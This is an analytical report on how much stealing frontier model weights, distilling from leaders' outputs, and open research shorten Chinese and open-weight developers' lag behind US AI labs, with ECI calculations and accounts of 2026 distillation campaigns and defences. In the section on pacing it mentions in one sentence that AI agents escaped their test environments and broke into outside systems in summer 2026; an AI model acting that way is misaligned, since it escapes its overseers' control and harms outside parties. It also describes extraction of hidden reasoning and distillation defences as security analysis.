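The unit is the point-month, a one-point lead held for one month. Epoch AI finds that the ECI frontier has risen 14 points a year, or about 1.17 a month, since the first reasoning models.

| Months after the theft | Advantage if L = 8 | Advantage if L = 4 |
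|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.3 points | 4.7 points |
| 2 | 7.0 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 4.7 | 0 |
| 6 | 2.3 | 0 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 37 point-months | 9 point-months |

Halving the lag quarters the total, because the thief starts half as far ahead and stays ahead for half as long. Delays cut the total by a larger share when the lag is short. If the theft happens late or the copy takes time to set up, the total becomes r/2 times the square of the time saved. With one month of set-up, the total falls to 29 point-months for the eight-month lag and 5 for the four-month lag.

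Point-months are a crude unit. Nine points for one month count the same as one point for nine months, but a thief planning a single attack would much prefer the nine points for one month.

### When the advantage outlasts the lag

The triangle assumes that the thief only runs the stolen model. A thief could also train it further, or use it to speed up research or teach a new model.

A stolen model could speed up the rival's own research. Suppose a model at level F lets the rival work k times as fast. Without the theft, the rival reaches F after L months and gets the speed-up only then. With the theft, it gets the speed-up immediately and builds its own model at level F after L/k months. It is then L − L/k months ahead of its old schedule, and it keeps that lead. For an eight-month lag, a 20% speed-up puts the rival 1.3 months ahead, and a doubling of speed puts it four months ahead.

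Epoch AI's *The limited benefit of recycling foundation models* (2023) models the other two uses. When an old model serves as a teacher, the new one learns from its outputs early in training. In a reinforcement-learning experiment the study cites, a student reached the baseline in as little as a tenth of the usual training steps. The study then asks how much this saves if a developer does it every year:

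*Aₙ = Cₙ + αAₙ₋₁*

Suppose a developer reuses an old model and a share α of its value carries over to the new one. If the developer's compute use grows g-fold a year, the compute needed to get the same result from scratch settles at g/(g − α) times what the developer uses. The study puts growth in training compute at 4.2-fold a year, so even perfect reuse (α = 1) gives a multiplier of only 1.3, equal to a little over two months of growth in compute. Counting better algorithms as well raises g to 10.5 and cuts the multiplier to 1.1, equal to about two weeks of growth.

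The study has each developer reuse its own model from a year earlier, trained with about a quarter of the compute. A thief could do better, because the stolen model may have been trained with more compute than the thief has available. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts a leading American lab's compute at about 3.5 times that of a Chinese counterpart. If the same ratio held for a single model and 90% of its value carried over, the stolen model would contribute about three times as much as the rival's own next training run. If the rival's training compute then grew 4.2-fold a year, the stolen model would contribute two-thirds as much as a new run after one year and a seventh as much after two. The benefit still fades, but it could easily outlast an eight-month lag.

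The study rates further training of old weights as less promising, because old weights come with an old architecture, which may learn more slowly than a new one. This handicap compounds if a developer keeps building on the same model, but it matters little to a thief who does it once. The study dates from July 2023, before reasoning models. DeepSeek later turned its base model into R1 for about a twentieth of what the base had cost, and Moonshot got from Kimi K3 to K3.1 Pro with post-training alone. Further training therefore seems to me the most serious of the three exceptions for a thief with a capable lab, though a thief without a lab can't use it.

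The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote a scenario in which China steals finished American weights and algorithmic secrets but still trails by three to six months through 2028, mainly because it has too few chips. The scenario is a forecast, so it can't establish how large the gains from theft would be.

### Eight points, but only four months?

The total depends on the square of the lag, so a disagreement of a few months matters a lot. Epoch AI reported an average lag of four months for January to May 2026, which corresponded to an average gap of eight ECI points. But at 14 points a year, gaining eight points takes 6.9 months. A theft would be worth almost three times as much with a 6.9-month lag as with a four-month lag.

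This is even stranger because Epoch AI itself compares the eight points to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out eight and a half months apart. Measurement error doesn't fully explain it either. Tech Jack Solutions gives the gap's 90% interval as 7 to 11 points, and even seven points take six months.

Frontier progress may have been faster than 14 points a year, but that would shorten the expected lag by about a month at most. To cover eight points in four months, the frontier would have had to rise at 24 points a year. It rose at about 20 points a year from Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 to GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026. But open-weight models were still at levels the frontier had passed earlier in 2025, so the pace should be measured over a longer period. It was 14 points a year measured from o3, and 16 or 17 measured from GPT-5.

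Two older figures also count against this explanation. In October 2025, Epoch AI reported an average lag of three months and a gap of seven points for the period since January 2023. For much of that time, the frontier rose only about six points a year.

The pace also did not pick up much after the spring. The trend line that Epoch AI fitted to models released up to June reaches 165.3 in early September, and Claude Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, scored 166, according to Mantell and Stewart. The rise looks much faster if measured from the standard GPT-5.5, which scored three points less than the Pro version.

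The puzzle remains even if the frontier moves in steps. Between releases, the frontier is below its trend line, which makes the gap in points smaller. It also passes the follower's level later than the trend line does, which makes the lag in months shorter. With regular releases, the two effects cancel out on average.

Measuring the lag day by day gives a better test. On 1 January the best open-weight model was DeepSeek-V3.2, whose level the frontier had passed 260 days earlier with o3. On 27 January Kimi K2.5 moved the comparison forward to GPT-5, and on 7 April GLM-5.1 moved it to Gemini 3 Pro. The lag ranged from 4.6 to 9.4 months, so its value on any single day depends heavily on when models were released. Over the whole period it averaged 6.7 months, very close to what an eight-point gap would suggest at 14 points a year.

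| Method, 1 January to 28 May 2026 | Average lag |
|---|---|
| Eight points at 14 points a year | 6.9 months |
| Daily count, September scores, no credit for near-ties | 6.7 months |
| Epoch AI's daily count, May scores, no credit for near-ties | 6 months |
| Epoch AI's daily count, near-ties count as matches | 4 months |

Most of the discrepancy therefore comes from Epoch AI's rule for near-ties, which counts them in the follower's favor, so four months is closer to a lower bound than a best guess. Six to seven months is the better estimate of the gap for a theft in that period, although Moonshot has narrowed it since.

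### How long did Claude Mythos Preview go unmatched?

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 as part of its Glasswing Project. The model has no official ECI score, only one on Anthropic's own version of the index. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* converts that score to about 161, with a range of 158 to 166.

This big advance at the top left the backward-looking lag unchanged. Kimi K3, released in July, scored between GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, which put it 4.4 to 5.3 months behind whether or not Mythos Preview existed. The forward-looking lag did depend on Mythos Preview, and the answer varies with the follower and the test:

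| Follower | Measure | Matched Mythos Preview? | Time after 7 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 Pro | ECI | Yes, on the estimated score | 16 days |
| Open-weight models released by mid-August | ECI | No; Kimi K3 came closest at 157.3 | over 4 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI's cyber index | Unclear | about 6.5 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | Probably | 6.5 months |

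Barry puts GLM-5.3's lag at six to seven months. Counting back from late October gives a window from late March to late April, and Mythos Preview came out in the middle of it. The evidence that K3.1 Pro matches Mythos Preview is indirect. Raschka finds K3.1 Pro level with Claude Fable 5.1, whose ECI score is five points above Mythos Preview's estimated score. The UK's AI Security Institute also found K3.1 Pro comparable in hacking to Claude Mythos 5, a later model in the same line as Mythos Preview.

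OpenAI would have gained nothing by stealing Mythos Preview on launch day, because setting up the copy would have taken longer than 16 days. If K3.1 Pro is a match, the same theft would have saved almost seven months for a government that was otherwise going to wait for open weights. Moonshot promised those weights for 4 November. Anthropic's employees had been using a version of Mythos Preview since 24 February, so stealing it before launch could have added up to six weeks.

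The case also shows how unreliable forecasts of the forward-looking lag are. In July, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* extended the trend for all Chinese models and predicted a match on 7 March 2027, 11 months after the launch. Moonshot's own trend gave a date of 23 December 2026, and K3.1 Pro arrived two months before that. Part of the error may come from the starting point, a preliminary score of 155.5 for Kimi K3. Epoch AI later scored it at 157.3, a difference equal to about seven weeks of progress at Moonshot's pace.

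### What if American developers slowed down?

All these lags describe a race in which the leaders go as fast as they can. After AI agents escaped their test environments and broke into outside systems in the summer of 2026, several heads of American AI companies called for "pacing", or deliberately developing frontier AI more slowly than they could. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (1 December 2026), tilmanr and Schaeffer argued that policymakers should ask what the gap would look like if the United States slowed down.

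They divide Chinese capabilities into two parts. The homegrown part comes from China's own chips, talent and data. The part derived from the United States comes from smuggled chips, purchased training environments, espionage, help from American models in research, and distillation, which they think deserves the most attention. If American developers slowed down, some of the progress derived from the United States would slow too. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) make the same point about theft in *How to pace the US frontier*, arguing that Chinese companies would have weaker models and worse algorithms to steal.

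A simple calculation shows how much depends on the split. Suppose China is eight points behind and both sides gain 14 points a year, but American developers then slow to seven points a year.

| Share of China's pace that depends on the American pace | China's new pace | Time to close the gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14 points a year | 14 months |
| Half | 10.5 | 27 months |
| All | 7 | never |

In the middle case, the gap shrinks from 8 points to 4.5 in the first year, but the backward-looking lag grows from 6.9 months to 7.7 because a slower frontier takes longer to cover each point. Anyone tracking only the lag in months would think the American lead was growing, even though China was catching up. tilmanr and Schaeffer are right about this, although the initial gap still determines how long a slowdown could last.

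Nobody has measured well how much of Chinese models' progress comes from American models. *America First* cites researcher Gavin Leech's rough estimate of what went into Kimi K3, but does not establish how confident Leech is in it. Recent news suggests that the American share is not trivial. BFM.ru (2026), citing Reuters, reports that chip export controls and tougher measures against distillation have slowed Chinese developers, and Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, says their models could end up as much as nine months behind. But the two kinds of restriction came at the same time, so their effects are hard to separate, and a chip shortage would hurt Chinese developers even if they took nothing from American models.

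Parrack thinks the United States has room to slow down because its main advantage is having about nine times China's AI compute, and a research lead of a few months matters less. Parrack also warns that the lead is illusory if China can steal the weights, and wants American labs to use the extra time to improve their security.

The calculation supports that warning. When China's pace falls to 10.5 points a year, it needs 9.1 months instead of 6.9 to gain eight points without stealing a model. A theft at the start of the slowdown would therefore save it two months more than the same theft would have earlier.

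## How much of the catching up comes from training on a leader's outputs?

Experiments show that small models can improve a great deal through distillation (training on a stronger model's answers). Nobody has measured how much a flagship Chinese model gained that way, but losing access to American models would more likely delay a capable lab by months than by years.

### From collected answers to a trained model

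The stronger model is the teacher and the model in training is the student. A developer usually works in four steps:

1. It writes prompts for the skill it wants and sends them to the teacher.
2. It saves the answers, with as much of the reasoning as it can get, and discards the bad ones.
3. It fine-tunes the student on the rest. The student predicts the teacher's text one token at a time, and training makes the token the teacher actually wrote more likely.
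4. It switches to reinforcement learning, in which the student attempts problems without help and earns rewards for solving them.

CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, explains that a teacher model can also clean training data or grade the student's attempts. Grading matters most for tasks where no simple program can check the result, such as converting a large piece of software to another programming language.

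The third step makes the fourth far more productive. In DeepSeek's method, a model learns nothing from a problem if all 16 of its attempts fail. Suppose a student solves a type of problem once in 1,000 tries. The chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds is 1.6% (1 − 0.999^16). If imitating a teacher raises the success rate to one in 20, that chance rises to 56%, and the student can learn from about 35 times as many of these problems.

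*Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) applies this idea to customer-service agents that have to look things up and make bookings. It notes that weaker models struggle to complete such tasks by themselves, which makes a record of a frontier model's actions very useful.

### What a closed model hides

In its original technical sense, distillation means training a student to match the teacher's full set of probabilities, according to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*. At each step a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Developers of closed models generally don't offer outsiders that full list, so a rival has only the text. The two kinds of training minimise different quantities:

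*with probabilities: −Σ p(v) log q(v)*

*with text only: −log q(w)*

Here p(v) is the teacher's probability for token v, q(v) is the student's, and w is the token the teacher wrote. Averaged over many samples, the second quantity equals the first, so text alone can teach the student the same thing, but it takes more text. If the teacher gives some continuation a 5% chance, a student with the probabilities learns that from one example, while a student with only text needs 20 samples on average to see that continuation once.

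On-policy distillation, in which the teacher scores the student's own attempts token by token, is also impossible without the teacher's probabilities. *Communicative On-Policy Distillation* (2026) avoids the need for them by letting the student consult a teacher in words during training. Tested without the teacher, a student trained with the full method scored 59.8, compared with 55.4 for one that only imitated the responses it got from consulting. On separate tests of software and command-line work, the 9-billion-parameter student came within 0.3 points of a 35-billion-parameter model of the same generation.

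A stronger model isn't always a better teacher, even when its probabilities are available. In *Proximity over Strength in On-Policy Distillation* (2026), two stronger models each lowered a 9-billion-parameter student's programming score when they took over as its teacher. First training the student on 1,110 demonstrations from one of these teachers did not clearly fix the problem. A small lab may therefore gain less from training on the newest frontier model's outputs than that model's test scores suggest.

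Losing the reasoning probably hurts more than losing the probabilities. *The Distillation Game* (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model, on reasoning from three commercial models and compared the results with training on questions and final answers alone:

| Training material | GSM8K (school mathematics) | MATH (competition mathematics) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Questions and answers only | 3.4% | 11.3% |
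| Gemini 3 Flash Preview's reasoning | 51.8% | 12.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6's reasoning | 53.6% | 16.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini's reasoning | 54.8% | 14.8% |

The reasoning greatly improved scores in school mathematics but added only one to five points in competition mathematics. Some of the gain in school mathematics may come from presenting answers properly, since a model that scores below 1% on school arithmetic is probably failing to do so. Summaries of the reasoning helped the student model less than the full version but were still useful, which matters because several closed services now provide summaries.

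### R1's students

DeepSeek ran the best-known experiment of this kind when it fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on 800,000 examples made with R1. Epoch AI compares the results by size:

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
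| Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student is much smaller relative to R1 than the table suggests, because R1 has 671 billion parameters in total. Even the smallest student scored 86% as high as R1 on MATH, but it scored barely a third as high on the harder AIME problems. On GPQA Diamond, it did little better than the 25% expected from guessing.

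Epoch AI estimates that distillation reduced the pre-training compute needed to reach a given score several-fold on GPQA and by multiple orders of magnitude on MATH, so judging the method by MATH alone would greatly overstate its benefit. Across a broad range of tasks, Epoch AI tentatively estimates a several-fold reduction, which it doubts is enough to make up for having a tenth as much compute.

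Its broader evidence is thin. Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of how it was trained. In some comparisons, OpenAI's mini models come close to the full-size models they learned from. For example, voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time. The mini models do worse on tasks that need a lot of factual knowledge.

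Epoch AI says in a note that R1's student models learned from its token probabilities. That fits poorly with a training set of 800,000 written examples, since training on text doesn't require probabilities. If the student models were trained only on text, the experiment is closer to what a rival could do with a closed model. But that text included R1's full reasoning, so the results still somewhat overstate what a rival could achieve.

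None of this evidence measures how much training on a leader's outputs helps a large follower that has already trained a strong base model. CNAS points out that measuring this would require training the same model twice, with and without the distilled data, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. Outsiders also lack the base models and the data.

### What American companies and agencies allege

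Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of having more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The companies mainly targeted Claude's coding, use of software tools, and reasoning for long tasks. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers, which could supply rewards for reinforcement learning. MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

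By September the numbers were much larger. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes campaigns by seven Chinese developers:

| Developer | Exchanges, February report | Exchanges, September report | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
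| MiniMax | 13 million | no count | – |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | – | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | – | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

The seventh, SenseTime, bought records of other people's conversations with Claude.

These counts are easily large enough to matter. Epoch AI estimates that the models distilled from R1 needed about 4 billion tokens, and that MiniMax could have collected 100 billion in the campaign Anthropic reported in February. But not every exchange is a training example. Alibaba also used Claude to help build its training software, and Zhipu used it to clean and grade data. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some customers' requests to Claude and presented the replies as coming from their own models. The counts come from Anthropic, which competes with the accused companies, and they measure use of Claude, not how much any model improved.

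American security agencies go further. In a joint advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) call distillation the "core" of these developers' strategy, which they infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Some of the advisory's details are hard to believe. For example, it lists GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but GPT-5 came out more than six months after R1. The agencies may mean later updates to DeepSeek's models, though they don't say so.

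They also allege that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Anthropic released Fable 5 only 37 days before Moonshot launched K3, so the data could have affected only the last stage of training. Anthropic's September report describes only one distillation case involving Fable, an attempt by Zhipu. Moonshot might have got the data through a reseller, but even if it did, training on Fable 5's outputs can't explain most of K3's ability.

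Training on a leader's outputs is common in China, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation that draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government records. In one project from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them, and built 10,750 examples in two languages to train a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the appeal is paying for an expensive answer once and using it many times. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

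### How the accused replied

The companies have said very little. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded publicly to the February accusations when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately answer questions about the agencies' advisory in September, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). The most specific reply is still DeepSeek's denial that it copied OpenAI's reasoning for R1.

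China's government has answered in their place. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, told the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears" and credited China's progress to self-reliance. In private talks in Chengdu in July, according to AsiaOne, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique but said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, though they made no concrete commitments.

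It is unclear whether distilling a rival's model without permission counts as theft in law. Distillation is legal, and American developers routinely use it on their own models. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) described unauthorised distillation as a breach of the companies' terms of service, which is a contractual matter. Using false identities or stolen payment details to get access is more serious, and CNAS thinks it may amount to wire fraud.

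### Does distillation explain the small lag?

An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' operations disagreed and gave engineering, algorithms, data and model design as other causes.

CNAS argues that such competitive companies would be unlikely to go to this much trouble if distillation didn't help. This is a good reason to think it helps, but the gain could be modest, since collecting answers is cheap compared with training a model. CNAS also notes that Chinese models do relatively well in science and software and worse on abstract puzzles. Distillation could produce that pattern, but so could a decision to work on the skills customers pay for.

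The timing doesn't support the official's case. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 report from the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), charts the gap between the best American and Chinese models on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The gap fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about three in January 2025, then grew to about nine by November 2025. The agencies say the campaigns have run since at least late 2024, so the documented period includes only the last few months of the narrowing but all of the later widening. Earlier campaigns may have gone unnoticed, and the gap might have grown even more in 2025 without distillation. SCSP accepts that the scores can't separate the gains from China's own engineering from those it got through distillation.

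In *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, Beren (2026) argues that people overstate how much training on a leader's outputs helps rivals catch up. Beren considers these outputs a very efficient way to get a model started on reasoning, but far from the main source of Chinese progress, and doubts that losing access to them would do massive harm. Kimi K3.1 Pro and R1 both depended on large base models that their developers had to train, and imitation does not replace the reinforcement learning that follows it.

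Followers can now also train on the outputs of open-weight models. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, expects developers to use the best of these models more. They are strong enough to replace Claude or GPT for much of this work and may be easier to learn from. They are a good substitute for a developer well behind the open-weight frontier, but they help Moonshot much less because it is already at that frontier and has no better open-weight model to learn from.

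Distillation most likely helps Chinese developers catch up faster in coding and other heavily targeted skills, and helps less with the rest. The evidence doesn't support the claim that distillation is the core of Chinese AI development. But the claim that Chinese developers no longer need it also looks overstated, given that Alibaba's campaign reached nearly three million exchanges a day.

### The defences of 2026

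Anthropic now has Claude summarise its reasoning, blocks requests that its detection software links to distillation, and can require proof of identity from suspicious accounts. It also tries to trace accounts to the organisation behind them so it can ban them together. With Fable 5.1, it restricted how new accounts can edit earlier parts of a conversation, because such edits had helped people extract hidden reasoning.

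The security agencies recommend subtly changing the answers given to suspected distillers, and laboratory results suggest that this can work. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026), a teacher model first reasons normally and then rewrites its reasoning to make it worse training material. Student models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters both did worse after training on the rewritten text. The separate rewriting step was essential. When the teacher was told to produce unhelpful reasoning from the start, students were within 3% of the accuracy they reached with clean text.

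The US government has moved more slowly. In a memorandum of 23 April 2026, the White House promised to help companies defend themselves and to hold foreign distillers accountable. A day earlier, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had unanimously approved a bill to identify and punish these distillers. In a Chinese commentary on the memorandum, Fudan University describes these measures as a new round of technology controls that reflects American unease about China's open models.

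CNAS explains why the defences let some distillation through. Resellers known as transfer stations mix distillation requests with ordinary ones and quickly replace banned accounts. A rival can also spread its requests over several cloud companies, some of which promise customers not to show their prompts to the model's developer. American companies that want to share information with each other worry about antitrust and privacy law.

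There is one documented success in blocking this kind of training. Zhipu tried to collect Fable's hacking skills before releasing GLM-5.3, but Anthropic's safeguards spoiled the results and Zhipu gave up. Its staff then turned to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American developer's top model, which they thought had weaker protection. The safeguards protected Fable but did not keep Zhipu from acquiring the skills, and GLM-5.3 ended up only six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's hacking index.

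No one has measured an effect on the lag itself. Reuters reported a slowdown in Chinese development, but chip controls may have caused it. Moonshot's K3.1 Pro still matched Fable 5.1 on one index within 52 days, so Moonshot either got around the new restrictions or didn't need Fable 5.1's outputs.

### What a complete cut-off would do to the value of a theft

If the defences did work completely, followers would take longer to catch up and a stolen model would save them more time. The compute saving gives a rough idea of how much longer. Suppose distillation lets a follower reach some level with 1/k of the compute it would otherwise need. Without distillation, it has to wait until more chips and better algorithms make up the difference. If these together multiply its effective compute by g each year, then:

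*extra lag in months = 12 × ln k / ln g*

Epoch AI's 2023 study of recycled models put g at 10.5. With that value, a threefold saving would correspond to 5.6 months, a twofold saving to 3.5 months and a 1.5-fold saving to about two months.

The lower figures are more plausible for a large developer. Epoch AI's several-fold estimate is based mostly on small models trained on the outputs of much larger ones, and a developer that lost access to a leader's outputs would still have its old data, its own reinforcement learning and the open-weight models. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing access would cause a temporary setback and hurt independent labs more than big technology companies. A setback for independent labs would still affect everyone who waits for open weights, because the best open-weight models currently come from Moonshot, which is one of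 those labs.

For the rival with a six-month lag, stealing the model on release day saved five months. If a cut-off adds two months to the lag, the same theft saves seven months, and the total advantage in point-months almost doubles.

A stolen copy would also be a better teacher than the developer's service. Whoever holds the weights can read the model's full reasoning, see the probability of every token and have the model score a student's own attempts, with no risk of being banned. Generating the few billion tokens needed to train the models distilled from R1 would take little compute compared with training a new base model. Blocking distillation through the service therefore gives a rival with a capable lab another reason to steal the weights, so developers that block it also need to protect their weights better.

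## How much do published research, open models and job moves help followers?

A developer that lost access to a leader's outputs could still read research papers, download open-weight models and hire people from its rivals. Open-weight models probably help most now, because they spare a follower the most expensive part of training. But nobody has measured how many months any of these saves an AI developer. The closest evidence comes from economists who measured how long firms took to copy each other in the 1980s.

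### How long copying takes in other industries

In 1981 the economists Edwin Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner published the first data on what it costs to copy a new product legally. Mansfield writes in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* that the sample was 48 products from major chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms in the northeastern United States. Rivals had already copied 34 of them, and the innovating firms supplied estimates for the other 14.

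On average, a copy cost 65% as much as the original and took 70% as long to develop. But about half the copies took either less than 40% as long as the original or longer than it. For about one product in seven, copying cost at least as much as inventing, often because the innovator had practical know-how that wasn't in any patent.

Mansfield's 1985 paper, *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?*, used data from 100 American firms. Rivals generally learned of a decision to develop something new within 12 to 18 months, and learned in detail how a new product or process worked within about a year. For products alone, Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987) report that rivals typically learned these details in six to 12 months in nine of ten industries.

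Together, the two studies imply a lag. Suppose a leader needs T months to develop a product, and a rival starts copying as soon as it hears of the project:

*lag = months until the rival hears + 0.70T − T*

If a project takes 18 months, a rival that hears about it after 12 months finishes 6.6 months behind the leader, and one that hears after 18 months finishes 12.6 months behind. GPT-4's followers were nine to 16 months behind, about as slow as followers in these older industries or slower. The best open-weight developers of 2026 are at the fast end of the older industries' range, or faster.

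The comparison is loose, because it combines averages from two different samples and an AI model is an unusual product. Rivals can test a model the day it comes out, which should make copying faster than it was for a chemical. But they still have to pay for their own training run, however much they know about the original.

Levin and colleagues ran a larger survey of about 130 lines of business. In 89 of the 129 that gave times, the typical respondent thought a rival would need one to three years to duplicate a major unpatented product. For an ordinary unpatented product, 85 of 129 said less than a year. The survey also asked how well different ways of learning about a rival's new product worked, on a scale from 1 to 7:

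| Way of learning | Average rating | Closest equivalent in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Independent research | 5.00 | A follower's own experiments |
| Taking the product apart | 4.83 | Querying a closed model or studying open weights |
| Licensing | 4.62 | Building on an open-weight model |
| Hiring the rival's researchers | 4.08 | The same |
| Publications and technical meetings | 4.07 | The same |
| Patent documents | 4.01 | Little used |
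| Talking to the rival's employees | 3.64 | The same |

Papers and hiring were rated equally for products, but for new production processes, a group of 43 industries rated hiring above everything else. Training a model is like a production process in that customers see the result but not how the developer got it. People who have done the work may therefore matter more in AI than the table's averages suggest.

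### Who still publishes

In 2017, Google published the Transformer, the design behind most current language models. In 2020, OpenAI published scaling laws, which predict how much a model improves with more compute and data. Any developer could use both. But OpenAI kept the method behind its reasoning model o1 secret, and followers got a full written recipe only when DeepSeek published the one it had used for its own reasoning model, R1.

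OpenAI had been disclosing less for years by then. Its 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size, its mix of training data and the compute used, but the GPT-4 report gave none of these.

Followers now publish more about their methods than the leaders do. DeepSeek had released seven major papers by April 2026, covering methods such as GRPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm behind R1, and multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory a model needs to generate text. OpenAI and Anthropic can read these papers, and Epoch AI notes that big AI labs still follow the academic literature.

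Leaders' papers don't seem to explain why lags are short. OpenAI described GPT-3's design in detail and revealed much less about GPT-4 and o1-preview, yet open-weight developers took longer to match GPT-3. Secrecy may still have slowed followers, because by 2024 they also had more compute and a cheaper way to reach the next level, which could have hidden the effect. But any slowdown was too small to stop the lag from shrinking.

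### Starting from someone else's base model

An open-weight base model lets a developer skip pre-training. A developer that downloaded R1's base model could have repeated the later training stages for roughly $300,000, a small fraction of the total cost. It would also have avoided the experiments that came before pre-training and saved the time pre-training takes, which is three months in Epoch AI's example.

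After ChatGPT came out, many Chinese developers built their first models on Meta's Llama and its architecture (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, *Beyond DeepSeek*, 2025). By September 2025 the borrowing had largely reversed, and Chinese base models were the starting point for 63% of new adapted models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them. Most of these adapted models are unlikely to rival frontier models, but some American companies do build serious products on Chinese models. Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, has said that it built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi (Fortune, 2026).

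It is less clear whether the leading Chinese developers still build on each other's models. In *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs*, people in the industry told AI Proem that most of them do. They said DeepSeek supplies a base model close to the frontier and everyone else concentrates on post-training. They gave Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 as examples, built on DeepSeek's V3 and V3.2. One person said people at their company believed that months of experiments could produce a worse model than waiting for DeepSeek's next release.

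AI Proem treats these claims as unverified, and the strongest version looks wrong. According to Nvidia's description of Kimi K2.5, Moonshot trained its own earlier base model on about 15 trillion more tokens, roughly as many as DeepSeek used for all of V3. Moonshot may have borrowed DeepSeek's design, but it evidently did not skip large-scale training. DeepSeek's rivals were also not simply waiting for it in April 2026. When the preview of DeepSeek V4 came out that month, it ranked only fourteenth on a coding leaderboard, behind GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6, which were already available.

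The same people described a market in second-hand training data. A leading American lab might pay about $10 million for a set of expert-labelled examples, with the vendor barred from reselling them for one or two months. Chinese developers then allegedly buy part of the set for $1–2 million. Some of the lag would then be the contractual waiting period plus the time needed to buy the data and train on it. Lambert's account of followers buying training environments at a discount makes this more believable, but nobody has published the contracts.

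### Where the researchers trained

Some of what a developer knows never appears in a paper or in a model's weights. *The Sources of Innovation* (von Hippel, 1988) explains that engineers often ask colleagues at competing firms for specialised know-how because they can't find it in publications, and working it out themselves takes time and money. Hiring those colleagues is a more direct way to get it.

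Moonshot shows how much one person can matter. Its founder, Yang Zhilin, earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and wrote widely cited papers with leading researchers there before starting the company in China in 2023. In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) followed the careers of 100 Chinese-born researchers, including Yang, who were working at American institutions in 2019 and had papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere.

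The return rate is only 10%, but it is a poor measure of what returnees take with them from the United States. One of the ten returnees founded the company that now makes the best open-weight models.

DeepSeek relied much less on people with American experience. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) used a public research database to trace the researchers who wrote the company's first five major papers. A June 2026 update from the Hoover Institution added two papers.

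| | Five papers, to February 2025 | Seven papers, to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Only ever at Chinese institutions | 55% | 54% |
| At an American institution at some point | 24% | 30% |

Of the 49 people in the first study with American experience, 31 had spent just one year in the United States.

Even these figures probably overstate the American influence, because the database seems to have merged some authors with other people of the same name. Zegart and Johnston list Wenfeng Liang among researchers who moved back and forth between China and the United States. DeepSeek's founder has the same name, but *Forget the Leaderboard* (Tech Buzz China, 2026) finds no period when he was at an American or other Western lab. Some of the supposed DeepSeek authors also have unlikely current affiliations, such as Boston Children's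 Hospital.

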